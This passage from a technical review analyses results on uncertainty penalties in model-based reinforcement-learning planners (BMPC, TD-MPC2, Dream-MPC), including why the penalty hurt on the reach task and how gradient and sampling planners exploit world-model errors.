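BMPC's return rose on five of these tasks and barely changed on two. The gain on simple balancing was more than four times its standard error, but most of the other gains could be due to chance. Without that task, the average for the other six still rose by 18%. These results are some of the best evidence that a penalty at evaluation can help an agent that learned online, because the same networks produced the scores with and without the penalty.

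The differences on the other two benchmarks are mostly too small to interpret. The change in BMPC's Meta-World average amounts to two more successful agents out of 24, and the change in TD-MPC2's to one fewer. Most of the Control Suite differences are well within the spread between runs. Spieler and Behnke write that the penalty hurt TD-MPC2 especially on high-dimensional problems, but this claim rests mostly on the reach task. On the four dog and humanoid tasks in the Control Suite, TD-MPC2's average fell by less than two points.

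Spieler and Behnke describe all their tasks as having a fixed length and no termination conditions, so early termination doesn't obviously explain BMPC's gains. If their HumanoidBench runs really had no termination conditions, a penalty in the acting planner can help on tasks outside the class for which Evers and colleagues recommend a penalty in reanalyze.

### Why the penalty may have failed on reach

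The penalty's quadratic growth could explain much of the loss on reach. If a return of 5,000 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a state is worth about 500 at γ = 0.99, and λ = 0.01 acts like an ordinary coefficient of 5. On simple balancing, BMPC's return of 489 corresponds to a value of about 49 and a coefficient of about 0.5. The penalty therefore had roughly ten times the relative weight on reach, where it did the most damage. In the offline experiment by Hansen and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the coefficient also turned a gain into a loss.

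TD-MPC2's result on reach is too bad for caution alone to explain. Its penalised planner scored 399, while its policy network scored 1,558 without planning. A planner that merely avoided risk should have stayed near the policy. When values are large, the penalty formula can make the planner avoid good states. Suppose the networks disagree by 5% of the value everywhere. If every state along a three-step plan has a value of 500, the four penalties add up to 500 and more than cancel the terminal value of 485. If every state has a value of 250, the penalties add up to 125, leaving about 118. The planner then prefers the worse plan, although the networks' relative disagreement is the same for both.

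This is an inference from the formula, and one result limits how far it applies. On the same TD-MPC2 networks, the gradient planner scored 2,751 on reach with the penalty, well above the policy's own return. The value networks' estimates may have been close together near the policy's actions but far apart across the wider range of plans that the sampling planner evaluated. A run with a smaller λ on reach would test this.

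### Do smaller value errors explain the small benefit?

Spieler and Behnke explain the weak ablation results differently. They argue that BMPC's value estimates are more accurate than TD-MPC2's, which leaves less for the penalty to correct. If accuracy were the main factor, the penalty should have helped TD-MPC2 more than BMPC. Instead, it lowered TD-MPC2's average performance and improved BMPC's on most of the HumanoidBench tasks.

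They support the explanation with an analysis of the running-dog task. TD-MPC2 overestimated its values early in training and underestimated them by the end, with a smaller gap than Lin and colleagues found. BMPC's errors were smaller. For this analysis they gave BMPC five networks that rate state-action pairs, whereas the BMPC agents in the main tests had two networks that rate only states. With state-only networks, the disagreement about the current state is the same for every plan, so it can't affect how the plans are ranked.

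TD-MPC2 underestimates values late in training, which might help explain why a penalty did not improve it, since subtracting more from a value that is already too low increases the error. TD-MPC2 also trains on the lower of two value estimates. The BMPC target that Spieler and Behnke give has no such minimum, so BMPC may have had more to gain from a penalty during acting. Both explanations are uncertain because the two agents also differ in their policies and training data.

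In the dog analysis, disagreement among the value networks was strongly associated with poor episodes. With BMPC's sampling planner, disagreement had a rank correlation of −0.88 with an episode's return and a correlation of 0.68 with the size of the value error. Spieler and Behnke take this as confirmation that planners should consider uncertainty.

These correlations are across episodes, but a planner has to compare plans from a single state. A dog that stumbles into an unfamiliar posture will earn less reward, and the networks will disagree more, even if every plan from there is equally uncertain. The error is also an absolute value, so it includes underestimates, which a penalty would make worse.

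The disagreement is also much smaller than the value errors. In the plots for the sampling planner, it averages less than 0.5, while the errors run from about 7 to 18. In a state worth 100, a disagreement of 0.4 produces a penalty of 0.4, or 1.6 over a whole plan. This can decide between plans with nearly equal scores, but it can't offset errors of that size. On the running dog task, BMPC's return was 678 both with and without the penalty.

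### Training with the gradient planner

Spieler and Behnke also trained agents that used the gradient planner from the start. They built these agents on TD-MPC2 because they thought a policy that imitated such a narrow search might settle too early on mediocre behaviour. Across four tasks, the gradient planner roughly matched TD-MPC2's own planner, doing better on simpler tasks and somewhat worse on the dog-running task. They attribute the worse result to less exploration.

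Dream-MPC removes the penalty on three tasks (acrobot, button press and reach), with three training runs each, and concludes that it matters more during training than on finished agents. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without final averages. As in the ablations of PL-MPC and MRS.Q, the penalty also changed the data the agents collected, so the curves can't show whether the penalty improved what the networks learned or only the choice of actions.

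Spieler and Behnke report that performance was quite robust to changing λ from the default of 0.01 to 0.001 or 0.1. In a state with a value of 100, λ = 0.001 is equivalent to an ordinary coefficient of 0.1. If a penalty this weak works nearly as well as the default, it is odd that removing the penalty matters much. With three runs per setting, some of that effect may be chance.

Not every agent needs a penalty to train with this planner. Spieler and Behnke combined the gradient planner with Dreamer without the penalty. After training with planning, the agent earned higher returns than ordinary Dreamer on four tasks with camera images, for example 298 against 182 on hopping and 836 against 751 for the running cheetah. Dreamer's plans are 15 steps long, which gives model errors more time to accumulate.

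A penalty may also serve a different purpose in a gradient planner than in a sampling one. A gradient planner uses the small changes to the actions that raise the predicted return, including changes that raise it only because a network is wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how such optimisation produces action sequences unlike the training data and drives the model into states it predicts badly. Its remedy is to train the model further on corrected versions of those sequences. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks gradients through the model's input states, so that the optimiser can't exploit errors there, but keeps gradients through the actions.

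Sampling planners exploit errors too, but they have to come across them first. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found that the cross-entropy method's final plan was an adversarial example, an input that exploits a network's errors, 52% of the time on one task, 16% on another and 7% on a third. Limiting the actions to their allowed range reduced the first rate to 37% and the third to 1%, but left the second unchanged. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) points out that one such error can also fill the elite set with similar bad plans.

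Dream-MPC takes only a short step from the policy, which limits how far it can follow an error, while the planners in TD-MPC2 and BMPC search widely without using a gradient. The benefit that Spieler and Behnke saw in training may therefore not carry over to a sampling planner. They did not train TD-MPC2 or BMPC with the penalty in those methods' planners.
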